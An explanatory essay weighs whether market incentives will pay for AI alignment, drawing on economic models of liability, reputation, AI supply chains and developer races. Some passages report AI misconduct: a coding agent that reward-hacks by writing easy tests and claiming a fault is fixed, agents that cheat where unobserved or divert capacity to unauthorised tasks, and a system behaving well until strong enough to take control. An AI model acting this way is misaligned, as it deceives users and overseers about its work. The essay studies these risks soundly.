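# Will economic incentives pay for AI alignment? The theory, and the record of safety investment after visible failures

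## The case that markets will pay for alignment

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Researchers disagree about how hard it will be and who will pay for it. One influential answer is that the market will, because an AI that does not do what people want is a bad product. On this view, companies will spend money to align their systems, and smaller failures will prompt repairs before a catastrophic one occurs. If that is right, alignment needs much less help from governments and philanthropists than many researchers suppose.

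A company might ask a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software with little supervision, to fix a fault in its billing program. The agent could write tests that are easy to pass, write code that passes them, and report that the job is done, even though the fault remains. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure of success without achieving the task's purpose.

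Rohin Shah, who heads alignment and safety research on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, described much the same cheat in an interview published in June 2026 on the podcast 80,000 Hours, and explained its cause. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries many sequences of actions and training strengthens those that end in a high score. Writing easy tests brings no reward on its own, but it makes a high score more likely one step later. Training passes that later reward back to the earlier step, so the agent learns to write easy tests.

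If an AI product makes mistakes in a company's invoices, the company finds out when its customers complain. It has lost money, it knows which product to blame, and it can buy from a competitor next time. The market argument is strongest in a case like this, and much of the dispute is over how many other cases are similar.

### Who bears the cost

Some people who lose from a fault cannot switch suppliers. The people with the wrong invoices, for example, never chose the coding agent. Economists call a cost that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer an externality. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent's developer could spend a further $10 million on testing. If the testing would save buyers $15 million, they will pay enough extra to cover it, and the developer goes ahead. If it would save buyers $4 million and strangers $30 million, the developer has no commercial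 reason to do it, although everyone together would come out $24 million ahead. When strangers stand to lose a lot, the safety spending that is best for the firm (the private optimum) can be far below the spending that is best once everyone's losses count (the social optimum).

People tend to conflate three questions: whether safety spending rises after failures, whether the market causes the rise, and whether the amount is adequate. A company could double its safety budget after an embarrassing failure, purely to please its customers, and still spend a tenth of what would be sensible for the world.

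A further difficulty is that published safety research is a public good. If a developer publishes a way to stop agents from writing easy tests, its competitors can use the method without paying for it, while the developer bears the whole cost. This is a reason to expect too little of such research from firms that care only about profit, though it also means that one generous firm can lower the cost of safety for all the others.

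The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system aligned. It can be negative, when alignment improves the product. Shah's example shows how hard it can be to tell even whether the tax is positive or negative. His colleagues at DeepMind found that they could remove the incentive to cheat by grading the two steps separately, the tests on how good they look as tests and the code on how good it looks as code, so that no reward passes from one to the other. The method works even when the grader could not have spotted the cheat, but it also gives a poor grade to a brilliant move that the grader does not understand. Shah still guessed that, at the ability levels of late 2025, grading each step would make models more capable overall, because the training process gets feedback on which steps helped. It would also take a lot more human labour. The DeepMind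 paper did not settle which of these effects is larger.

Some people who build AI companies call an investment an "alignment windfall" if a company expects it both to help with aligning very powerful future systems and to improve its finances within 3 to 12 months. Training a model on human feedback is the standard example. Another is the AI research assistant that Elicit sells, which breaks a research question into small steps that a user can inspect. Customers stake their reputations on the answers, so a trustworthy process is most of what they are paying for.

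The time limit in that definition matters because start-ups tend to plan a month or two ahead. They will take the windfalls they know about, but a measure that pays off in five years, or whose only benefit is helping the industry avoid a disaster, will look to them like an inefficiency. Advocates of windfalls accept this. They expect competition to eliminate safety measures that cost money, so they want people to look for profitable ones, and they also support regulation.

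### Five premises

Spelled out, the market argument needs five things to be true.

1. Misalignment costs the buyer something.
2. The buyer can detect it.
3. The seller profits from removing it.
4. Small failures come before large ones.
5. Repairs reach the cause of a failure, and do more than hide the symptom that people noticed.

Companies will spend money on making their products behave if buyers are harmed by misbehavior, notice it, and reward the seller who fixes it. Few people dispute this modest conclusion. It is reassuring about catastrophes only if dangerous faults also produce warning signs while they are still small, and the people who see those signs fix the underlying cause.

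These claims can be tested with different kinds of evidence. Comparing the histories of industries whose failures hurt customers with those of industries whose failures hurt workers or neighbours can show how much it matters that the buyer is the victim. Researchers can test whether buyers detect misalignment by offering people a choice of answers and recording whether they prefer the correct one or the pleasing one. Evidence on profit comes from what customers buy, and from share prices, court awards and insurance terms after something goes wrong. Evidence on repairs comes from statistical studies of firms after accidents, experiments that retrain a misbehaving model and then test it in a new setting, and now the conduct of AI companies after the incidents of 2026.

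The order of failures differs from the other conditions. It depends on how smoothly AI abilities grow, and on whether a system able to do great harm would have shown the same fault earlier, when it was weaker. The history of boilers or aircraft offers little help with that second point, because an AI system, unlike a boiler, may behave well only because it is being inspected.

### The optimists of 2019

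In 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, interviewed five people who were relatively hopeful that advanced AI would turn out safe. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, reported that their hope often rested on the belief that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) would arrive gradually and that people would fix problems as they found them. She also noticed that little of their reasoning was technical. It seemed to her that economists and sociologists should study whether researchers stop to correct a broken system or hack around it and redeploy.

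Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made the claim most directly in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. His main reason for optimism was that he expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and people to learn from the smaller failures. He gave the example of fairness research, much of which followed after someone noticed that AI systems treated groups of people unfairly. He granted that companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, but thought they were right to because the benefits outweighed the harm. He estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry most about the long-term future, and called the number extremely rough.

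The fairness example is weaker evidence than the market argument needs. The people an unfair system misjudges are often applicants or suspects, and seldom the organisation that bought it. Researchers still responded, but Shah pointed to a large amount of research, which doesn't show that products were fixed. Nothing in the example shows that profit drove the research either.

Profit plays a small part in Shah's version. Summarising the interviews in his newsletter, he wrote that people would solve the problems "because nobody wants to build unaligned AI". Extinction would be as bad for the developers as for everyone else. This appeal to self-preservation and ordinary conscience could hold even if customers paid nothing extra for safety. But if developers did not believe in the danger, it could fail however much customers paid. Shah said he would worry more if the risk were real and people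 still disagreed about it when powerful AI arrived.

Adam Gleave, another Berkeley doctoral student, came closer to making a market argument but was more doubtful of it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he said that many commercially valuable uses of AI would require progress on alignment. For example, researchers had already found that they could not write down a formula for good performance on many tasks, and had turned to training systems to imitate people. He expected them to work on broader versions of these problems as AI improved. But he also thought the field was obsessed with flashy results, and doubted that it would put much effort into reliability "until they're facing really strong external or commercial pressures". He said that self-driving cars, where the risks were very obvious, had a reasonably good safety record.

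Gleave, whom AI Impacts had sought out as an optimist, was far from confident in the market. He gave a 20–30% chance that the field would solve safety by default as long as it wasn't completely careless, and about a 10% chance that the problem was so hard that probably nothing would help. He put the rest of his probability in between, where extra work might change the outcome.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that progress mostly consists of many small improvements. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from year to year after about 1800, and the few most heavily cited research papers account for a small share of total citations in every field. He saw no reason to expect AI progress to be less even. He therefore expected problems to appear in concrete form before it was too late, and thought society would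 do better to wait, since it would later know more and have more to spend. He compared founding a field decades too early to asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war. He made an exception for the scenario in which AI leaps far beyond human ability in one place and almost at once, but he thought other people overrated its probability.

Hanson also believed that human-level AI was at least a century away. The pace of AI since 2019 has made that estimate less plausible, and much of the case for waiting depended on it. His point about smoothness does not depend on the date. If waiting is sensible, small safety budgets in the early years are not evidence against the market argument. A better test is whether safety spending rises when warning signs appear.

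### Shah six years later

Shah recorded a new interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, on 4 December 2025. He still expected to see many of the problems in advance and to do something about them. He said researchers could already work on some, such as how to oversee a system whose arguments people struggle to follow.

At some point AI systems become strong enough to take control, and a system that knew where that point lay could behave well until it had passed it. Safety methods that work before that point have to keep working after it. He therefore took little comfort from the good behaviour of the models of the day, because the difficulties that had first worried him, he said, mostly did not arise until systems were more capable. If he was right to concede this, customers' satisfaction with current models is also weak evidence about later ones.

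In the interview, Shah advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic, meaning that they care but can do only a few things at a time. A model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, following instructions and command of many languages, and a change that improves safety may damage something unrelated. When DeepMind responds to a safety problem in a released model, it mostly leaves the model alone and adjusts the filters around it. Filters are quick to change, but they address symptoms, and Shah noted that they will not solve everything.

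He also said that DeepMind had kept a safety team since before he joined, and that the company "didn't really need to spend" the money. He meant this as proof of good faith, and it is fair evidence of that. But it counts against the market argument, because the head of the team does not describe its budget as something customers forced or rewarded.

Shah's other comments in the interview suggest that concern about safety at DeepMind rose with the power of the technology, and that visible failures and lost customers had little to do with it. For some years outsiders published ways to trick chatbots into answering forbidden questions, and took the ease of it as a sign that developers could not control their models. According to Shah, DeepMind had not been trying to stop these tricks, because it saw no serious misuse that they would enable. It started trying once the models were capable enough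 for misuse to matter. DeepMind also used to ask its researchers what had changed their minds about safety. With one exception, he recalled, they named an advance in AI capabilities.

Shah expects AI progress to stay gradual relative to the computing power and labour that go into it, but he says that if AI takes over AI research, a great deal of progress could happen in a short time. He believes alignment research would speed up too, provided companies devote computing power to it, because it is so similar to other AI research. He is less hopeful about governments. Paul Christiano, another of the 2019 optimists and now a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that much faster gains are likely in 2027 and 2028, as 80,000 Hours reports. In that case, small failures may still come before large ones, but firms would have less time to learn from each and make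 repairs.

### A seller's version

The most commercial form of the argument comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He and his colleagues left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, and they then found that their safety work helped them sell. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarized his view more strongly, saying that enterprises want models that people can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. One of his executives, Kate Jensen, summed up the sales pitch with a question: "Does the model do what you asked it to do?"

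Amodei has a commercial interest in his claim, though that does not make it wrong. He applied it only to business customers. Companies that serve consumers, he said, tend to end up selling advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive, against their users' interests.

Kahn's account of what reassures business customers also mixes harms to the customer with harms to other people. According to Kahn, many customers feel that Claude is harder to trick into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a biological weapon. A leaked secret hurts the customer, but a biological weapon would hurt strangers, and the customer's interest in preventing that is mostly to avoid bad publicity. Kahn adds that Claude has won business largely by being better at tasks such as coding, and that its price could become a weakness as rival models catch up.

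In February 2026, however, Amodei himself admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). An updated story from Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself with its safety work. Both remarks can be true, because some safety work raises profits and some reduces them. But if all of a company's safety work paid for itself, it would not have to balance safety against profits.

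### Patches, and buyers who cannot tell

The sharpest disagreement in 2019 was over what people do when they find a fault. Bergal had the impression that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long known for its pessimism about alignment, expected developers to have incentives to hack around problems and redeploy. Shah knew of the disagreement but could not say what caused it. One reader of his newsletter sided with the pessimists, writing that in machine learning culture people apply fixes until something looks as if it works and then use the result.

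MIRI has a second reason for pessimism, which doesn't assume that developers are lazy or dishonest. As Shah summarised it, MIRI thinks the problem is so hard that trial and error will produce only solutions that appear to work. Even an honest engineer with a generous budget would then end up with such a solution. With the coding agent, a lazy engineer would block only the particular easy test that a customer complained about, while an honest one would retrain the agent until nobody could find a false test. Either repair would satisfy the customer, but even the retrained agent may have learned to cheat where nobody looks rather than stopped cheating.

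Christiano's objection starts from that customer. When another researcher argued that giant technology companies would surely try to make their systems do what the companies want, Christiano replied that for many uses people will be reasonably happy with misaligned systems. Such a system seems to do a good job, keeps the board of directors content, and passes the best audits that humans can follow. Commercial incentives may therefore not be enough to produce a safe level of alignment. Christiano is not a pessimist by the standards of the field. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* lists several ways he thought the world might escape disaster, and Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, reported his view that people who were not yet worried might well become so as human-level AI drew near.

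He did not deny that companies will eventually put great effort into the problem. He worried partly about timing, because few people were working on it, a research field is hard to expand quickly, and AI might advance too fast for work that starts late. The point about contented buyers is more serious, because more spending does not resolve it. A company can spend heavily on alignment and direct all of the money at what its customers can see. The billing company learned of its fault from angry customers within a month or so. A company that lets an AI system run a whole division, and relies on reports the system helped write, may get no similar warning.

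The strength of the objection depends on how well buyers and auditors can see through appearances, and on whether they improve as fast as the systems do. In 2019 neither side had much evidence. Shah told AI Impacts that historical case studies of how people had dealt with new technologies could change his mind about whether the AI community would handle problems by default, which he considered an important disagreement between himself and others. Christiano said he could learn from watching how well the relevant institutions solved analogous problems. Bergal suggested a more specific test, which was to look for recent cases in which technology companies fixed faults in their software at the expense of short-term profit.

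## How much safety a profit-seeking firm buys, and how much would be enough

Simple arithmetic shows how much a purely profit-seeking company will spend on safety, and how far that can fall short of what everyone else would want.

Suppose an AI developer is about to release a product that might fail once, badly, and do $1 billion of damage. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the chance of failure is 10%. Every $5 million of testing removes a little under two-thirds of the risk that remains, so the early money achieves much more than the late money. (All these figures are imaginary.) If s is the spending in millions of dollars, the chance of failure is

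p = 0.10 × e^(−s/5)

The developer wants to make s + pL as small as it can, where L is the part of the damage, in millions of dollars, that it will have to bear itself. An extra $1 million of testing lowers the expected loss, pL, by about a fifth, so testing pays for itself as long as pL is above $5 million. The developer stops when pL has fallen to 5, which happens at

s = 5 × ln(0.10L/5)

| Damage the developer bears (L) | Safety spending | Remaining chance of failure | Expected cost to everyone |
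|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $3.5 million | 5% | $53.5 million |
| $400 million | $10.4 million | 1.25% | $22.9 million |
| $1,000 million | $15.0 million | 0.5% | $20.0 million |

The last column adds the safety spending to the expected damage, whoever suffers it.

A developer that expects a disaster to cost it $100 million, mostly in cancelled contracts, spends about $3.5 million on safety and releases a product with a 1 in 20 chance of disaster. It ignores the other $900 million of damage, an externality that falls on other people. If it had to bear the full $1 billion, it would spend about $15 million and the chance would be 1 in 200. The extra $11.5 million would prevent $45 million of expected damage.

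Now suppose that an embarrassing failure at another company leads customers to punish such failures twice as hard, so that L rises to $200 million. The developer doubles its safety budget to about $6.9 million and halves the risk to 2.5%. The market has made the developer spend more on safety after a failure, but the risk is still five times what it should be.

The same gap affects whether the developer releases the product at all. If it bears only $100 million of the damage, its testing and expected loss come to $8.5 million, so it will release anything that earns more than that. If it bore all the damage, it would release only products that earn more than $20 million. A product worth $12 million in all would therefore go on sale, even though the testing and expected damage come to more than $50 million.

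The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries, suggests that AI may have this problem. It says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and that much of the potential harm from AI falls on third parties. In one of its examples, people use a system to make intimate images of others without consent, and the victims suffer the psychological and social harm. Competition can worsen the problem, because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

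The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) offers a counterargument. Over the long term, a risky release could damage users' trust and the company's reputation, which might give the company stronger reasons to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. In the example, a company that thinks further ahead has a larger L. But this was a conjecture, because direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking at the time.

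### Damage greater than the firm can pay

Courts can turn strangers' losses into the developer's own by ordering it to compensate them. But even a perfect court cannot collect more than the developer has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would make him liable for $30,000, since either would take everything he owns. A developer with $400 million will likewise behave as if the worst possible damage were $400 million. It will spend about $10.4 million and leave a 1.25% chance of failure, which is two and a half times the best level. (Spending on safety also leaves slightly less money for victims to claim. Shavell set this complication aside as unimportant, and here it would lower safety spending by less than $0.1 million.)

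This shortfall is smaller than the one the externality caused, but it grows with the size of the possible disaster. If the damage could reach $100 billion, the developer would still spend $10.4 million, because it would still have only $400 million to lose. The best amount would be about $38 million, so the risk would be 250 times too high. Shavell also proved that a party with few enough assets takes no care at all. In the example, this happens when the developer has less than $50 million, because even the first dollar of testing then saves it less than a dollar.

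Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million of assets that is considering building a nuclear power plant, which could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

The incentive also depends on the liability rule. The example so far assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the damage it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than proper care. Shavell showed that this gives a stronger incentive, because proper care removes the liability. If a court regards $15 million of testing as proper care, a developer with $400 million can spend that amount and owe nothing, or spend $10.4 million and face an expected liability of $5 million, for a total of $15.4 million. It will therefore take proper care, but a developer with $300 million would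 find it cheaper to be negligent.

Economists don't all agree that negligence rules have this advantage. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. A negligence rule also works only if a court can determine what proper care would have been. Bengio and colleagues point out that harms from AI are hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that the developer shares responsibility with the companies that build on its model and the people who use it.

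Another remedy is to make risky firms insure themselves for the full damage. They will seldom do so voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. Whether compulsory insurance helps depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful a firm is. In Shavell's model, if the insurer can observe this and sets the premium accordingly, the firm takes the best level of care. If it can't, the firm takes no care at all, since the insurer pays whatever happens. Shavell (2005) came to a similar conclusion about incentives in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

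An insurer would have trouble judging how careful an AI developer is. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. An inspector might therefore see how much a developer spent on safety without knowing what the money achieved. AI start-ups may be the hardest to influence. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the struggle to survive probably pushes them to take even less care over rare disasters.

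### What customers can enforce

Where the victims are customers, L depends on how they react. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that reaction is enough to make a firm keep its promises. They imagined a market in which no court enforces promises and no manager values honesty for its own sake. Buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but if a firm cheats one buyer, all buyers soon learn of it and never buy from that firm again.

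Even in this market, where all customers learn when a firm cheats, firms cheat if competition has pushed prices down to cost, because they then have no future profits to lose. Customers get the quality they were promised only if prices are high enough that the profits on future sales are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

Suppose a company earns $2 million a year above its costs and would lose that income if it skipped $30 million of testing. At an interest rate of 5%, the income is worth $40 million today, so the company would pay for the testing. A start-up that doubts it will exist in five years might discount the future at 20%. The same income would then be worth only $10 million, so the start-up would skip the testing.

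Amodei's claim that businesses value trust is more credible while Anthropic can charge well above its costs. If rival models force its prices down, as Kahn thought they might, Anthropic will have less to lose by disappointing its customers.

Klein and Leffler expected the mechanism to work best for things that people buy often and to fail where a dishonest seller can expand output enormously at little extra cost. Their extreme case was money, because the issuer can print so much of it cheaply. Software is closer to money than to hamburgers in this respect, although a shortage of computing power limits how fast an AI company can expand. The more serious problem is that they assume buyers always find out when they have been cheated, while the contented board of directors in Christiano's example does not.

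*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives examples of customers responding to what they heard about a product's safety. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Odwalla, a juice company, lost 90% of its sales in 1996 when E. coli in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's US sales fell by 69% over fears that its cars accelerated by themselves, although a US study later blamed the drivers. Customers also reward safety, which has let Volvo charge more for its cars. If buyers understand that a $25 guard on a chainsaw will save them $100 in accidents, the manufacturer will fit the guard without any law.

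The article concluded that product liability law is not worth its cost for many widely sold products. Customers and regulators already press for safety. Legal expenses exceed a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim, and studies of several widely sold products had found no measurable gain in safety from liability. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) published a response in the same law review, so the question is not settled, but the article is still about as strong a case for market forces as legal scholars have made.

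Polinsky and Shavell expected customers to react weakly when harm is small, infrequent, hard to trace, concealed or many years away. When the victims are strangers to the firm, such as fishermen after an oil spill, the firm faces no market penalty, and the case for making it pay for the harm is stronger.

Chatbots are among the most widely sold products in the world, and newspapers report on them constantly. By this reasoning, a chatbot that visibly hurt its users would lose many of them, and its developer knows this. A rare catastrophe that mainly harmed people who don't use the product would meet almost none of the conditions for this market pressure. The developer may also misjudge how safe its product is. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early attempt to apply the economics of product safety to AI, argues that a company with wrong information about a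 product's safety will not supply as much safety as its customers want.

### An AI supplier and its business customers

Many people use AI through a company that rents the model from another company. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models this arrangement mathematically, with one provider selling access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such advice would hurt the agency's reputation but not the provider's.

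Things happen in a fixed order.

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Everyone anticipates the later steps, so it is easiest to start near the end, at the third step, when an agency knows how safe the provider's model is. The agency's accident costs per sale are b/N^β, where N is the amount of useful safety data behind its chatbot, b measures how harmful accidents are, and β measures how fast data reduces these costs. Each batch of data reduces them by less than the one before, so the agency adds data until the next batch would cost more than it saved. This gives it a target for N. If the provider's training falls short of the target, the agency adds just enough data to reach it. Otherwise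 it adds nothing. Up to the target, extra effort by the provider therefore only replaces effort by the agencies.

Tsoy found that the agencies set this target higher than the level that would maximize their combined profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others, but much of what it gains is their loss. With five agencies whose holidays are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, with β equal to 1), the formulas give a target about 50% above that level.

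In the same case, the target is slightly below the level that would be best for the industry and its customers together, and even that level doesn't account for the direct harm that accidents do to customers. So Tsoy's "overinvestment" means more safety than shareholders would like, but not necessarily more than the public would. Competition doesn't always raise safety. It also shrinks each agency's profits, and each agency's target falls when more agencies enter the market.

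By assumption, the provider suffers no loss of reputation and no liability when a chatbot misbehaves. It gains from safety only because the agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model, and it has to share the extra value with them in the bargaining. Suppose it gets half, the agencies pay by subscription, and they still do some training of their own. If the provider's effective contribution grows with the square root of its data, it will gather only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry.

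The agencies would be better off if they pooled their money to pay for more safety. But each negotiates alone, after the provider has already made its investment, and none has a reason to reimburse it in full. Tsoy says only that the provider *may* underinvest, because rivalry between the agencies can also encourage it to invest more. Rivalry makes each agency value safety more than the industry as a whole does, and when the provider does all the training, it can charge fees that reflect this higher value.

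A moderate minimum standard for the provider's model can therefore raise both safety and the industry's profits, because it makes the provider do the extra training the agencies could not arrange themselves. A very strict standard might drive the provider out of the market.

This supports the modest version of the market argument, since the developer receives some of what the agencies will pay for safety. It does not extend to catastrophes, which Tsoy explicitly excludes. The model covers lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. If a coding agent has learned to cheat where nobody looks, its cheating may not decline in this way, and it would not hurt the agency's reputation until somebody noticed.

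### When the AI agent diverts the work

Tsoy treats a faulty AI much like an unreliable machine. In the Bank for International Settlements paper *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) instead assumes the AI has its own objective, and asks whether ordinary prices could restrain a misaligned agent even if nobody paid to align it.

In Pinter's model, firms own AI capacity, and each firm's AI agent divides that capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. In a software company, the unauthorised task might be reward hacking. The agent's objective includes both the firm's expected profit and a score for the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but cannot control how the agent divides the capacity.

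If agents throughout the economy divert more, programmers have less useful AI to work with and become less productive, so firms want fewer of them at the current wage. Because the number of programmers is fixed, wages fall until firms are willing to employ them all. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Since profit counts in the agents' objective, they divert less than they would have if wages had not fallen.

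Pinter then adds a danger that everybody shares. The more capacity agents divert in total, the higher the chance of a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output. A disaster reduces profits but not the agent's score, since a coding agent can get credit for passing a test today whatever happens later. If there is a 10% chance of losing half of all output, the agent can expect the firm to keep 95% of the profit from useful work. If the chance rises to 40%, that share falls to 80%, while the score is worth as much as before. Diversion therefore makes further diversion more attractive, which weakens the restraint that prices provide.

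The same economy can then end up in either of two states. If agents expect others to divert little, they expect a low risk, which makes useful work worth more, so they divert little themselves. If they expect others to divert a lot, they expect a high risk and divert a lot too. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Profits and consumption are high in the first state and low in the second. If the chance of disaster did not depend on what the agents did, only one outcome would be possible.

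In Pinter's model, owners can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive to their agents, but people are not necessarily better off when every firm does more of it. With more useful AI work available, firms compete for programmers and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, and some of the diversion comes back. When all firms instead move a little money from AI capacity to verification, diversion and the risk of disaster both fall, with no loss of useful production.

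No single firm has enough reason to make that move, because each takes the shared risk as given when it decides how much AI to install. In the basic model, firms install too much. Pinter also gives a two-industry example in which one industry installs too little, so a simple tax on AI capacity would not always help.

I would not lean heavily on the price mechanism, a cautious reader might say, and the reason is in the assumptions.

 

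Wages can restrain an agent only if its objective includes its firm's profit and it has the information to respond to changes in that profit. Pinter suggests that an agent's objective might include profit, for example if the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing power. But developers train coding agents on test scores, and that training need not connect an agent's objective to its employer's wage bill. If the objective gave no weight to profit, wages could fall to any level without changing what the agent did.

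To gauge the magnitudes, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply a single outcome with relatively little diversion, and the shared risk adds little to it. Their pessimistic scenarios imply much larger losses. Pinter calls this exercise exploratory, and it can't replace measuring how agents behave.

### What an adequate budget might be

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) tries to estimate how much the world should spend to avoid a catastrophe, which neither model does. US government agencies typically value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger will arrive within 10 to 20 years, this could justify spending 5–10% of national income every year to reduce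 it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

By the same arithmetic, a company would count only a small part of the loss. At $10 million per life, a 1% risk of death for 340 million Americans comes to $34 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion that created this risk, and would be destroyed along with everyone else, has an expected loss of $10 billion. If its 10,000 owners and employees also count their own lives at the same value, that adds $1 billion. Shah was right in 2019 that nobody wants to build an AI that kills them, but by this measure profit and self-preservation together account for only about one three-thousandth of the American loss. Jones does not make this calculation, but does refer to "huge externalities" from what AI companies do, and considers the outcome without intervention almost certainly inefficient.

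People may be willing to pay a great deal to remove a risk that money cannot remove. Jones therefore built a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption today and spending x on reducing the chance of extinction, which is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

This is the curve from the developer's example with a floor added. The risk is δ₀ if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes it. At the best budget, one more dollar is worth as much when consumed today as when spent on raising the chance of living out the rest of one's life. The basic version gives no weight to future generations.

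In Jones's central case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year. If the risk is only 0.5%, the best budget falls to 8.3%.

Because nobody knows the right values, Jones drew them at random ten million times. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the draws. For the United States, 1% would be roughly $290 billion a year. When Jones allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, instead of 2%, the average rose to 20.7%. Separately, counting a future population the size of today's raised the average from 8.1% to 18.4%.

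But in 33.1% of the basic draws the best budget was zero. As with the developer that has less than $50 million to lose, even the first dollar spent on safety would bring less than a dollar of benefit. By Jones's rule of thumb, the best budget is zero when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the central case), the number of years (10), and what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP (0.6). In the central case the product is 3. If safety spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would drop from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

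The result therefore depends heavily on how well safety spending works, which Jones had not measured. For the draws, Jones assumed that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0% and 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. The 65.1% is a share of these assumed cases, so it is not the probability that a large budget is worthwhile. Someone who accepts the 1% risk could still defend a small budget by arguing that current alignment research achieves very little.

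But that would be a poor argument for leaving matters to the market, because Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. If spending cannot make it much safer, the optimal choice in the model is to spend nothing and accept the risk. The model leaves out the option of not developing AI, whereas Shavell's electric utility could choose not to build the plant.

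## What competition between developers does to safety spending

Every AI developer has a reason to be careful, because a catastrophe that wiped out the industry would ruin them all. But a careful developer may lose its customers to a careless one, and it would still be ruined if the careless one caused the catastrophe.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success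 at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take n teams that know nobody's skill, not even their own. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, so it gains εes/µ. The cut does harm only if this team wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

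s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so each has less reason to take care.

What the teams know about one another also changes the danger. With e = 1 and µ = 2 (so that skill can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions), the formulas give these chances of disaster:

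| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak will take risks with safety to try to win. A team that knows it is ahead takes only as much risk as it needs to stay there, so it can be safe if its lead is comfortable but not if a rival is close behind. Teams that don't know where they stand take neither kind of risk.

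One exception is that extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

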